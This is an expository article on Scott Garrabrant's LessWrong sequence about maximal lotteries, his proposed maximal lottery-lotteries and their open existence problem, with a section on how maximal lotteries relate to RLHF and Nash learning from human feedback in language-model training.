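# Scott Garrabrant on Maximal Lotteries and the Aggregation of Preferences

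## Maximal lotteries and why Garrabrant recommends them

A maximal lottery is the outcome of a voting rule that sometimes picks the winner at random, with odds that depend on the voters' rankings. The rule dates from the 1960s and belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can decide when its members disagree. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, recommended it in a sequence of four posts on the forum LessWrong on 17 October 2022. In the posts, Garrabrant introduces voting theory, argues for maximal lotteries, proposes an extension (a lottery over lotteries) and asks whether the extension always yields an answer. The posts are about elections and do not discuss AI. They also do not discuss Nash bargaining, which Garrabrant took up in a separate series that began the following month.

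### Four criteria for a voting rule

Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, starts from a wider definition than the usual one. A voting system is a function. Its input is an electorate, meaning a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which gives every candidate a number from 0 to 1 for one voter. Its output is a lottery, a probability distribution over the candidates. Voting theorists, on his account, tend to add four assumptions:

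1. The number of candidates is finite.
2. The function uses only the rankings that the utilities imply, with ties allowed.
3. The output gives a single candidate probability 1.
4. The input is a finite list of voters who count equally.

Garrabrant keeps the first two. He drops the third because a great deal depends on it, and the fourth because it hardly matters. He also assumes that only the proportions of voters matter, so doubling the size of every bloc doesn't change the result.

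He then sets out the criteria he uses to judge a rule. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, and the Condorcet criterion requires that this candidate win with probability 1. Consistency requires that if two separate electorates give the same result, their union gives it too. Participation requires that no voter get lower expected utility by voting than by staying home. Clone independence requires that if every voter ranks a group of candidates next to one another, replacing the group with one of its members leaves the other candidates' chances unchanged.

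Neither consistency nor participation implies the other, but Garrabrant observes that practically every serious proposal satisfies both or neither. A rule without participation can produce the "no-show paradox", in which your favourite loses because you voted.

A rule that always names one winner cannot satisfy both the Condorcet criterion and consistency, as an example with nine voters shows. Among the first six, two rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by four votes to two), so the Condorcet criterion doesn't determine the winner. Suppose the rule picks a. Among the other three voters, two rank the candidates a, c, b and one ranks them c, a, b, so a beats both rivals and must win. Since both groups elect a, consistency requires that all nine voters together elect a as well. But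 among all nine, c beats both a and b by five to four, so the Condorcet criterion requires that c win. If the rule had picked b or c from the first six, relabeling the candidates in the other three voters' rankings would produce the same contradiction.

Young and Levenglick proved the general result in 1978. Brandl and Brandt note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) that with three candidates, electorates of up to nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. Garrabrant told a commenter he would bet that the conflict remains even if the rule can use the voters' full utility functions. He would win, because the nine-voter example does not depend on limiting the rule to rankings.

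Among deterministic rules, plurality and the Borda count satisfy consistency. (Under Borda, each voter gives 0 points to their last choice, 1 to their second-to-last, and so on.) Ranked pairs and the Schulze method satisfy the Condorcet criterion and clone independence but not consistency, and Garrabrant finds them inelegant. A rule that may randomise can avoid this conflict by giving a, b and c a one-third chance each in the first electorate above and electing a for certain in the second. The two results then differ, so consistency no longer constrains the result for the combined electorate.

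### How the rule works

Comparing two lotteries takes three random draws: a candidate from lottery A, a candidate from lottery B, and a voter. A dominates B if the voter is at least as likely to prefer A's candidate as to prefer B's. A maximal lottery is one that dominates every other lottery. Such a lottery always exists, even though domination can form cycles, just as majority preferences can.

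Suppose there are five voters. Two rank the candidates a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b by a margin of 1 (three votes to two), b beats c by 3 (four to one), and c beats a by 1 (three to two), so there is no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c. One can check this by comparing the lottery with each candidate in turn, weighting the margins by the lottery's probabilities.

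| Lottery against | from a (3/5) | from b (1/5) | from c (1/5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 × 1/5 | +1 × 1/5 | 0 |
| b | +1 × 3/5 | 0 | −3 × 1/5 | 0 |
| c | −1 × 3/5 | +3 × 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with every candidate and therefore with every mixture of candidates, so it dominates them all. In a three-way cycle like this one, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 3, 1 and 1. Brandt's *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* gives an example with the same three rankings and blocs of 4, 3 and 5 voters. In that example, a beats b by 6, b beats c by 2 and c beats a by 4, so the lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

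Garrabrant uses a game to prove that a maximal lottery always exists. Alice and Bob each choose a candidate independently. Alice's payoff is the probability that a random voter prefers her candidate minus the probability that the voter prefers Bob's, and Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Alice has a mixed strategy (a lottery over candidates) that guarantees her an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever Bob does. That value is zero because the players are in identical positions. Alice's lottery therefore has an expected payoff of at least zero against every lottery Bob could use, so it is maximal. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly. The lottery is unique if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between candidates.

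Maximal lotteries satisfy the Condorcet criterion. If c is a Condorcet winner, any lottery that gives some probability to other candidates loses to the certain election of c, because the two tie when the draw produces c and a majority prefers c when it produces anyone else. Such a lottery cannot be maximal, so the only maximal lottery is the certain election of c.

For consistency, suppose a lottery A is maximal in two electorates. A voter drawn at random from their union comes from one electorate or the other. In either case, the voter is at least as likely to prefer A's candidate to a rival lottery's as the reverse, so the same holds for the union. A is therefore a maximal lottery of the union, though not necessarily the only one. If two electorates have exactly opposite preferences, every lottery is maximal once they merge, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig point out in *Consistent Probabilistic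 Social Choice* (2015). They also show that electorates with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare.

Maximal lotteries were already decades old in 2022. Brandl and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with the idea, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn with proposing it independently and studying it in more detail in 1984. Fishburn also gave it its name. Kreweras's version considered only who beats whom and ignored the margins, so in the five-voter example it would give each candidate a one-third chance.

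### The uniqueness theorem

Garrabrant also makes the stronger claim that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, consistency and clone independence. He takes this from Brandl and colleagues, whose main theorem is slightly different. It says that only maximal lotteries satisfy both consistency and composition-consistency, a stronger form of clone independence that also determines how clones divide their probability. For example, suppose a rule gives a and b equal probability. Then b′, a clone of b, enters, and the rule would give b two thirds in a contest between b and b′ alone. Composition-consistency requires the rule to give 1/2 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/6 to b′. Garrabrant's version appears in a remark after the theorem, with clone independence and the Condorcet criterion in place of composition-consistency.

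"Only" here means only among functions that meet some background conditions. The function depends solely on the fraction of voters who hold each strict ranking. It returns a set of lotteries, nearly always just one, and any mixture of lotteries in the set is also in the set. Small changes in the electorate must not change the set abruptly (formally, the function is upper hemi-continuous). With one voter and two candidates, the candidate the voter prefers wins. Probabilities are rational numbers, and there are infinitely many possible candidates.

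Most of these assumptions are mild. Brandl and Brandt have since extended the main theorem to ordinary electorates of finitely many voters, with a weaker continuity condition and real-valued probabilities, though the version with the Condorcet criterion still needs rational ones. Their setting does need the infinite stock of candidates, because with any finite stock of five or more, some other function passes both tests and occasionally returns lotteries that are not maximal. Garrabrant's one-line summary is therefore fair, but the theorem will persuade only someone who already accepts all three criteria. Random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of one randomly drawn voter, satisfies consistency and clone independence and fails only the Condorcet criterion.

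### Random dictatorship and the 51% test

Garrabrant regards maximal lotteries and random dictatorship as incomparable, and offers a quick test for choosing between them in which 51% of voters prefer the first of two candidates. Someone who thinks the first candidate should win for certain should probably use maximal lotteries, while someone who thinks that candidate should win with probability 51% should probably use random dictatorship.

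He connects the test to democracy as a substitute for war, with votes standing in for the resources each side could bring to it. Maximal lotteries imitate a war that the larger side is sure to win, while random dictatorship imitates one that each side wins with a probability proportional to its resources. One commenter was not sure the analogy supports random dictatorship, and it does seem to restate the choice between the two methods more than settle it.

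Some of Garrabrant's other considerations favour random dictatorship, and others favour maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof: a voter acting alone never gains by naming anyone but their true favourite. According to Brandl and colleagues, it is the only strategy-proof rule that never elects a candidate when there is another whom everyone prefers. Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof, though no voter can manipulate them when there is a Condorcet winner. But random dictatorship is vulnerable to bad actors. If one voter in a thousand wants a disastrous candidate, that candidate wins one time in a thousand, whereas under maximal lotteries a candidate whom nearly everybody ranks last has no chance. Garrabrant also believed that maximal lotteries would give higher average utility on random utility functions, but said he had not checked. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison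 by Fishburn and Gehrlein that supports him for two candidates, where majority rule gave higher expected voter satisfaction than the proportional lottery.

Maximal lotteries also randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas random dictatorship does so in almost every election. Garrabrant uses this to reassure readers who dislike the idea of choosing public officials at random. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with 15 voters and a standard spatial model of political opinion, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates and 59% of the time with fifty. Even so, Brandl and colleagues expect lotteries to be highly controversial in something like a US presidential election, and suggest them for small repeated decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch.

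A commenter asked for a rule between random dictatorship and maximal lotteries, under which a 75% majority might win 95% of the time. Someone in the thread suggested drawing a random sample of voters and running maximal lotteries on the sample. A sample of one gives random dictatorship, and larger samples approach maximal lotteries on the whole electorate. With a sample of nine, a candidate with 75% support wins a majority about 95% of the time, almost exactly as the commenter asked, and one with 51% support does so about 52.5% of the time. Like random dictatorship, this method fails the Condorcet criterion.

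Garrabrant closes his case with a joking plan for "fixing" US presidential elections. The two parties play the roles of Alice and Bob, polarisation makes them care only about winning, and turnout falls until a single random voter decides. At least one reader suspected he was trolling.

### Maximal lotteries in language-model training

Machine-learning researchers came to the same rule while working on a different problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, scoring is in effect an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof that, with unlimited comparisons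 and freely adjustable scores, the usual reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count fails the Condorcet criterion and is sensitive to clones. Sensitivity to clones matters more here than in politics, because a language model can produce the same answer in any number of paraphrases.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose aiming for the maximal lottery instead. In their main example, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority puts blue first, but RLHF favours red because red has a Borda score of 7, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green.

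Their main theorem applies Garrabrant's game to answers instead of candidates. It shows that if a model is chosen to maximize the guaranteed chance that its answers are preferred to those of any rival model, counting indifference as half a win, its distribution over answers is the maximal lottery. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2023, has almost the same objective. A corollary removes the remaining difference by showing that data on which answer people picked is enough if they choose at random when indifferent.

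To test the idea, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2b, a small Google model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of colours. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method related to Nash learning. On the five-person example, the RLHF model answered "red" and the self-play model answered "blue", each with probability close to 1. When green was removed, both answered "blue". With three voters whose preferences form a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about 33% of the time, while the RLHF model gave a single arbitrary colour.

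These runs confirm the theory, but it could hardly have failed with one prompt, at most three possible answers, and a self-play model that got its win rates directly from the comparison data instead of learning them. The paper also presents the green experiment as showing independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that a third option should not affect the choice between two others. The property holds there because blue was a Condorcet winner throughout. It fails in the cyclic case, where removing one colour would turn an even split between the other two into a certain win for one of them.

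Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit Kreweras, Fishburn and Brandl's group, and do not cite Garrabrant. Both they and Garrabrant cite the paper by Brandl and colleagues, but he bases his uniqueness claim on that paper, while they base theirs on a different theorem, published by Brandl and Brandt in 2020. That theorem shows that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets a version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which no deterministic rule can meet together.

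A few months later, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) provided better evidence for the rule in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which studies how much average utility a training method can lose when users differ. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. It depends on β, which is higher the more reliably people pick the answer they like better. Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can improve on that if each user supplies one comparison. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β or without bound, while Nash learning's stays the same.

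*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. Without this mismatch, RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the optimum. The large advantage of maximal lotteries in average utility therefore depends on how developers collect their data.

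A lottery that is optimal for the electorate as a whole can also do badly for particular groups within it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows this for the choice among language models, using votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The paper groups the votes by the language of the prompt. A modified "robust" lottery, which spreads its probability over models with complementary strengths, substantially raised the win rate in the worst-served group.

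Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to maximal lotteries themselves, and their opening example is in effect Garrabrant's 51% test. Two groups of evaluators are almost equal in size, and both RLHF and Nash learning give the slightly larger one everything, so a tiny shift in the numbers reverses the outcome. Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite to receive a probability at least roughly proportional to the group's size, and they want a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Maximal lotteries meet neither requirement. They also fail monotonicity, the requirement that moving a candidate up in someone's ranking never lower that candidate's chances. In the three-way cycle, if a voter moves a above b, a's margin over b grows, which raises c's probability and lowers a's.

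Random dictatorship passes all of these tests, but a developer who prefers the 51% answer cannot simply switch to it. Random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, and populations with different first choices can produce identical pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons and use those sizes to build the model's answer probabilities.

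## Lotteries over lotteries: Garrabrant's own proposal

After recommending maximal lotteries, Garrabrant described an election in which they give a bad result. Three voters must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader, which is anarchy. Each voter gets utility 1 from leading and 0 if someone else leads. Anarchy gives everyone utility e, which is between 0 and 1/3. Two of the three voters prefer anarchy to any given leader, so anarchy is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. But all three voters would prefer a leader picked at random, which would give each of them an expected utility of 1/3.

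Maximal lotteries miss this because they compare lotteries by drawing a candidate from each. Whichever leader is drawn, two voters out of three prefer anarchy, so the lottery over leaders loses 2 to 1 even though everyone prefers that lottery to anarchy. Garrabrant doesn't blame the rule, because no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish this case from one where anarchy is worth 0.9 to everyone instead of 0.1. The rankings would be the same, but anarchy would then be the right answer. His own proposal therefore drops the restriction to rankings.

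The idea predates 2022. In *Thoughts on Voting Methods*, Demski (2020) imagined three parties that would each plunder the other two, and a fourth candidate who would plunder everybody, slightly less effectively. The fourth candidate beats each party head to head but has the lowest total utility of the four. A commenter on that post credited "Scott", presumably Garrabrant, with observing that the Condorcet criterion makes more sense if random outcomes count as candidates. The commenter then sketched a game in which two players each propose a distribution over candidates and compete for votes, which is the core of the 2022 proposal. The commenter was suspicious of the game, because they had disliked ordinary maximal lotteries and saw this as "the same thing one level up".

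### Two draws

A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. To pick a winner, one draws a lottery from it and then a candidate from that lottery.

Comparing two lottery-lotteries, S and T, also starts with draws: a lottery A from S, a lottery B from T, and a voter v from the electorate. The voter then compares A with B by expected utility. Writing v(A) for the average of v's utilities, weighted by each candidate's chance in A, S dominates T if

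P(v(A) > v(B)) ≥ P(v(B) > v(A)).

A maximal lottery-lottery is one that dominates every other. The voting system outputs each candidate's overall chance of being picked when a lottery is drawn from the maximal lottery-lottery and a candidate is then drawn from that lottery.

The rule therefore samples from the outer lottery, while voters average over the inner one. When a commenter asked what would be lost by merging the levels, Garrabrant answered that each way of doing so brings back an old problem. If the rule samples at both levels, voters compare individual candidates, as in the ordinary maximal lottery, and anarchy wins. If voters average at both levels, they compare overall chances, and majority preferences over those can run in cycles, so there may be no unbeaten option.

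The leader example has such cycles. When e is 0.1, the voters have the following expected utilities, where 50/50/0 means that voters 1 and 2 each lead with probability one half.

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Even split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50/50/0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0/60/40 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50/0/50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The even split beats anarchy 3 to 0, but 50/50/0 beats the even split 2 to 1. Voter 3 can then propose 0/60/40, which beats 50/50/0 but loses to 50/0/50. Every split loses to another, because someone can always propose taking one voter's share and dividing it between the other two.

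A commenter who worked through these comparisons doubted that any maximal outcome existed, then calculated that the even split and 50/50/0 tie, each winning with probability 2/9. That calculation is correct if the rule draws a candidate from each split, as ordinary maximal lotteries do, but 50/50/0 wins if voters compare the splits by expected utility.

The solution is to randomise over splits, so that someone proposing a rival split doesn't know whose share to take. The outer lottery has to range over many splits. Drawing one of the three leaders and installing that person for certain gives everyone the right overall chance, but it loses 2 to 1 to both anarchy and the even split. Garrabrant's next post, *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, compares the problem to Colonel Blotto, a game in which two officers secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In the three-leader example,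 a maximal lottery-lottery does exist, and it gives each leader a 1/3 chance overall and anarchy none.

### What voters report

One commenter wondered how a ballot could list every possible gamble. Voters only need to give a number for each candidate, because those numbers determine their expected utility for every lottery. Multiplying all of a voter's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any comparison between v(A) and v(B), so the rule doesn't depend on whether voter 1 would enjoy leading more than voter 2 would. Under a rule that adds up utilities, by contrast, a voter who doubled their numbers would double their influence. James Payor, who discussed the sequence later, thought it important that the rule both counts voters' full preferences about trade-offs and ignores the units in which they state them.

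Another commenter worried about the zero in the leader example, arguing that if losing means the winner tortures you and your family, a two-thirds chance of losing is far worse than anarchy. Garrabrant does not appear to have answered, but his definitions resolve the example itself. Zero marks only the worst option on the ballot, and a voter who prefers anarchy to a one-third chance of leading has, by definition, an e above 1/3, so the example does not describe that voter.

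The worry is a stronger objection to the way the rule ignores how large one person's loss is compared with another's gain. If 51% of voters slightly prefer a candidate who would torture the other 49%, that candidate wins with certainty. The commenter thought that democracies work because losing is temporary and largely reversible, and that a losing side will rebel if the result is worse for it than fighting. Voters could include the harm from a rebellion in their scores, but a majority that expected to win the fight might still back the candidate.

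Voters may also misreport their preferences. Score voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total, encourages voters to give every candidate a 0 or 1, and a commenter asked whether lottery-lotteries have a similar weakness. The reply left the question open. Later, after someone proposed the same rule in the thread *Is this voting system strategy proof*, Garrabrant wrote there that it is not strategy-proof. At first he cited the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any deterministic rule with at least three possible winners either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards dishonest voting. He then added that the theorem might not literally apply and gave a more specific reason: the equilibrium sometimes takes so much from a voter that the voter is left indifferent, and the voter can limit that loss by lying.

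A commenter in the thread gave an example in which a voter gains by voting dishonestly. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and each assigns their middle candidate a utility of 0.8. If everyone votes honestly, by symmetry each candidate has a one-third chance of winning and each voter has an expected utility of 0.6. If the first voter pretends to like b best, two of the three ballots rank b first, so b wins for certain and the first voter gets 0.8.

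A larger electorate doesn't remove the incentive. If the voters in the first bloc switch one at a time, their true utility starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.8, so at least one switch must raise it. The person who proposed the rule in the thread thought this example would break any sane voting system. It does break ordinary maximal lotteries, but not random dictatorship, under which the first voter's lie would give b a two-thirds chance and c a one-third chance, for an expected utility of about 0.53.

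### Lottery independence

Garrabrant's main argument for the new rule is that it satisfies a criterion he calls lottery independence. A voting system meets this criterion if adding a lottery over the existing candidates to the ballot, as an extra candidate, never changes anyone's chance of election. Voters score the lottery at its expected utility, and if it wins, a draw from it decides who takes office. Garrabrant presents the criterion as a stronger form of clone independence, because a lottery candidate is like a clone of an existing candidate who is chosen only after the election.

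Maximal lotteries fail the test in the leader example. If a candidate called "random leader" is added, it beats anarchy 3 to 0 and each named leader 2 to 1, so it becomes the Condorcet winner and anarchy's chance falls from 1 to 0. If 50/50/0 is added as well, it beats both anarchy and "random leader" and loses to nobody, which leaves voter 3 with no chance of leading. The outcome therefore depends on which lotteries are nominated. Garrabrant's rule in effect nominates every possible lottery and then runs maximal lotteries on the enlarged ballot, so a further lottery candidate adds nothing new.

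Garrabrant says that voting theorists would not normally consider this criterion, since it makes sense only for rules that can randomise and that collect utilities. One commenter thought the criterion was hard to reject where randomisation is possible, and did not accept the defence that nobody had asked the voters how they felt about lotteries.

However, random dictatorship also satisfies the criterion, because a mixture of candidates is never anyone's sole favourite, so the criterion does not favour Garrabrant's rule over random dictatorship. In the leader example, random dictatorship also gives each leader a 1/3 chance, without using the voters' utilities. But it would still do so if anarchy were worth 0.9 to everyone, even though all three voters would much prefer anarchy to that lottery.

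### The lottery Condorcet criterion

The second criterion, the lottery Condorcet criterion, covers that case. It requires that a candidate win with probability 1 if they would beat every other lottery over the candidates in a one-on-one election. It is weaker than the ordinary Condorcet criterion because fewer candidates qualify. Anarchy at 0.1 is a Condorcet winner but not a lottery Condorcet winner, since it loses to a random leader, while anarchy at 0.9 is both.

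Garrabrant acknowledges that his proposal fails the Condorcet criterion. This is the first thing he normally checks in a new voting system, and he says he would usually stop reading when a system fails it. He argues that the criterion suits rules that use only rankings. When a rule can also use voters' utilities and randomise, there is sometimes a lottery that everyone prefers to the Condorcet winner, but the ordinary criterion forbids choosing it.

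This is persuasive when e is below 1/3, but his own rule has trouble with slightly higher values. Suppose anarchy is worth 0.4. All three voters prefer anarchy to a random leader, yet 50/50/0 still beats anarchy 2 to 1. A maximal lottery-lottery, if one exists here, must therefore give the leaders some chance. Any leader gives the three voters an average utility of only 1/3, so the overall average falls below 0.4. If the rule treats the voters alike, each of them has a lower expected utility than under anarchy. Garrabrant had faulted maximal lotteries for choosing something that everyone would trade away. His own rule does the same here, because voters compare the lotteries that the outer draw produces, not the overall chances. The problem disappears when e reaches 1/2, because no split can then give two voters more than anarchy does.

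Garrabrant conjectured that maximal lottery-lotteries are the only voting system that satisfies consistency, lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion. This would resemble the uniqueness theorem for ordinary maximal lotteries, but with one criterion strengthened and another weakened. He warned that everything in the post was conjecture, and the part about consistency soon looked doubtful.

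Garrabrant originally argued that the new rule must inherit consistency and participation because it is just maximal lotteries over a larger set of candidates. If the same lottery-lottery is maximal in two electorates, it is also maximal in their union. But the voting system outputs only each candidate's overall chance, and two electorates can reach the same overall chances through different lottery-lotteries, in which case the argument shows nothing about the union. In edits to the post, he wrote that he now thought it more likely that the rule is inconsistent, and guessed that the characterisation is false as written. He suspected that a weaker form of consistency, or a stronger form of participation, could fix the characterisation.

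### What a majority can still force

Under the new rule, as one commenter objected, 51% of voters can still elect whomever they like by scoring that candidate 1 and everyone else 0, however the other 49% vote. A majority that shares a favourite doesn't need to exaggerate its scores. Each member prefers that candidate to every other lottery, so the candidate beats them all, and the lottery Condorcet criterion requires that the candidate win.

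Payor raised the related difficulty that the outer lottery must account for every coalition that could form a majority, and a small shift in the electorate can push a coalition past 50% and abruptly change the result. He had considered a model in which votes against an outcome cancel votes for it, so that an evenly divided electorate gets nothing, but he found no elegant justification for it and lost interest.

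The commenter who raised the 51% objection also proposed a repair that uses the result of random dictatorship as a benchmark. It admits only lotteries that every ballot rates at least as highly as the benchmark, and looks for a maximal lottery-lottery among them. Any group with x% of the vote can then guarantee its candidate at least an x% chance by scoring that candidate 1 and the rest 0. The commenter compared this to MaxParC, a voting method from Heitzig and Simmons's *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020). They wanted minorities to have an equal share of effective power even when everyone votes strategically.

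With two candidates and a 51–49 split, the only lottery that passes is the benchmark, so the repaired rule gives the same answer as random dictatorship. Now suppose there is also a compromise candidate, whom everyone gives 0.9, while each side gives its own candidate 1 and the other side's 0. The original rule elects the majority's candidate with certainty. Under the repaired rule, the minority must get an expected utility of at least 0.49, so the majority does best by giving the compromise candidate a chance of about 54% and its own candidate about 46%. The minority is far better off than under the original rule, but it gets exactly its guaranteed 0.49, while the majority gets about 0.95 and so takes the whole gain over the benchmark.

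Garrabrant accepted that his proposal is majoritarian in a reply to *Geometrically Maximal Lottery Lotteries Exist*, a later post by the pseudonymous Lorxus. The post changed the definition of dominance and so arrived at Nash bargaining, under which a majority that agrees on a favourite is not guaranteed to get it. Garrabrant replied that he likes Nash bargaining and does not like majoritarianism, but that he had meant lottery-lotteries as "a steelman of majoritarianism", the strongest version of a view he does not hold.

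## Whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists

Garrabrant's rule works only if every election has a maximal lottery-lottery, but he could not prove that one always exists. He conjectured that for any finite set of candidates and any electorate, some lottery-lottery dominates every other. In the last post of the sequence, *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, he asks readers for a proof.

### Where the game proof breaks

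The proof for ordinary maximal lotteries still works if the rule allows only a finite list of lotteries. Alice and Bob each pick a lottery from the list instead of a candidate, and voters compare the two by expected utility. Alice's best mixed strategy is a lottery-lottery that dominates every other lottery-lottery over the list.

But there are infinitely many lotteries over even two candidates, and a game with infinitely many options may have no equilibrium. If Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the larger number wins, every strategy almost always loses to a large enough number. An equilibrium is guaranteed if the set of options is compact (roughly, bounded and containing its own limit points) and payoffs change continuously with the options. The set of lotteries is compact, but the payoffs are not continuous, because a voter who only slightly prefers Alice's lottery still supports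 it fully. When Alice changes her lottery slightly, that voter can go from supporting her to being indifferent to supporting Bob, which makes Alice's payoff jump.

Compactness alone is not enough, as an example with five voters shows.

| Voters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose the rule allows only a for certain, b for certain, and the mixtures that elect x with probability 1/n and a otherwise, where n is any whole number. This set is compact, because the mixtures approach a as n grows. Here b beats a by two votes to one, with two voters indifferent. Every mixture loses to a and beats b by three votes to two, and a mixture with less x beats one with more x by the same margin.

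Suppose a lottery-lottery puts probability α on a, β on b and γ on the mixtures in total. On average, a rival offering a beats it by γ − β votes, a rival offering b by α − γ, and a rival offering a mixture with a tiny chance of x by nearly β + γ − α. If the lottery-lottery is maximal, none of these margins can be positive. Then α ≤ γ and β + γ ≤ α, so β must be 0. Since γ ≤ β, γ and α must be 0 too, which is impossible because the three probabilities sum to 1. So no lottery-lottery is maximal here, and each one loses to some option by about 1/9 of a vote or more. The conjecture allows every lottery over a, b and x, so this example doesn't refute it, but a proof would have to rely on those additional lotteries.

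Auctions have similar jumps, because a slightly higher bid can win the whole prize. Garrabrant and another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, went through several papers on such games and found nothing they could apply.

### Finite approximations

Garrabrant points out that running an election does not require the conjecture. If voters choose only among lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for some large n, the finite proof guarantees that a maximal lottery-lottery exists. It is unique if the number of voters is odd and their utilities contain no coincidental ties. He guesses that these solutions converge as n grows and that their limit is a maximal lottery-lottery for the unrestricted problem, but he has proved neither.

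The finite version loses some of the rule's appeal because it does not satisfy lottery independence. With n = 1, it is the ordinary maximal lottery, which fails this condition. With a larger n, adding a lottery to the ballot as a candidate can still change the result, because mixing it with the other candidates produces lotteries that the rule did not previously allow. Without a proof of convergence, a large n is not guaranteed to make this effect small.

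Garrabrant tried the finite version on an election with three voters and three candidates. He gives results for two values of n, the larger of which is 30 and allows 496 lotteries. The candidates' overall chances of winning were 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 for one value of n, and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 for the other. He called this slight evidence of convergence, which is fair for a single election.

The outer lottery looked much less simple than those three numbers. Its probability was scattered in irregular clusters across the triangle of possible lotteries. Garrabrant guesses that maximal lottery-lotteries usually have a fractal structure, except when one candidate wins for certain. He suspects that the equilibrium conditions would naturally put some probability outside the triangle, where there are no lotteries. Cutting it off at the edge would force a correction inside the triangle, which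 would force further corrections. If he is right, the solution will usually have no simple formula, which makes existence harder to prove.

### Colonel Blotto and the three leaders

Some cases have a simple solution, and comparing them with the Colonel Blotto game helps to find it. In the continuous version of that game, each officer has one unit of troops to divide among the battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and the officers split it if they send equal numbers. Each officer wants to win as many battlefields as possible. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), Borel studied such games in 1921, and Roberson worked out in 2006 how an optimal strategy distributes troops to each battlefield.

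An election becomes a Blotto game if each voter is treated as a battlefield and the voter's expected utility as the number of troops sent there. Each candidate is then one way of deploying troops, and each lottery is a weighted average of those deployments. This game differs from the original only in which deployments the officers may use.

Leaving anarchy aside, the example of three would-be leaders is the same as the original game with three battlefields, since each leader gives one voter one unit of utility. In one solution, each leader's share (their chance of leading in the lottery drawn) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3, and the three shares always sum to 1. One can produce such shares by drawing a number s uniformly between 0 and 1/3 and assigning the shares 2/3 − 2s, 1/3 + s and s to the leaders in random order.

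This is a maximal lottery-lottery even when anarchy is on the ballot. Suppose a rival lottery gives voter i an expected utility of xᵢ. If xᵢ is at most 2/3, the rival wins that voter with probability 3xᵢ/2 and loses with probability 1 − 3xᵢ/2, a difference of 3xᵢ − 1. If xᵢ is above 2/3, the rival always wins the voter, and the difference is 1, which is less than 3xᵢ − 1. Over all three voters, the rival's advantage is therefore at most

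3(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 3.

The three voters' utilities sum to 1 if the rival always picks a leader, and to less than 1 if it gives anarchy any chance, because anarchy is worth less than 1/3 to each voter. The rival's advantage is therefore never above 0. The 50/50/0 split, which beats an even split by two votes to one, only ties with this solution. If anarchy is worth 0.1 to each voter, it wins each vote only 15% of the time.

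### The commenters' attempts

The most developed attempt used a machine learning algorithm to build a sequence of lottery-lotteries, choosing each one to do well against all the earlier ones while staying as spread out as possible. The commenter showed that no smoothly spread rival can keep beating the sequence's average by a fixed margin. To finish the proof, the commenter needed to show that whenever any rival beats a lottery-lottery, a smoothly spread rival does too, and that the averages have a limit that performs as well as they do.

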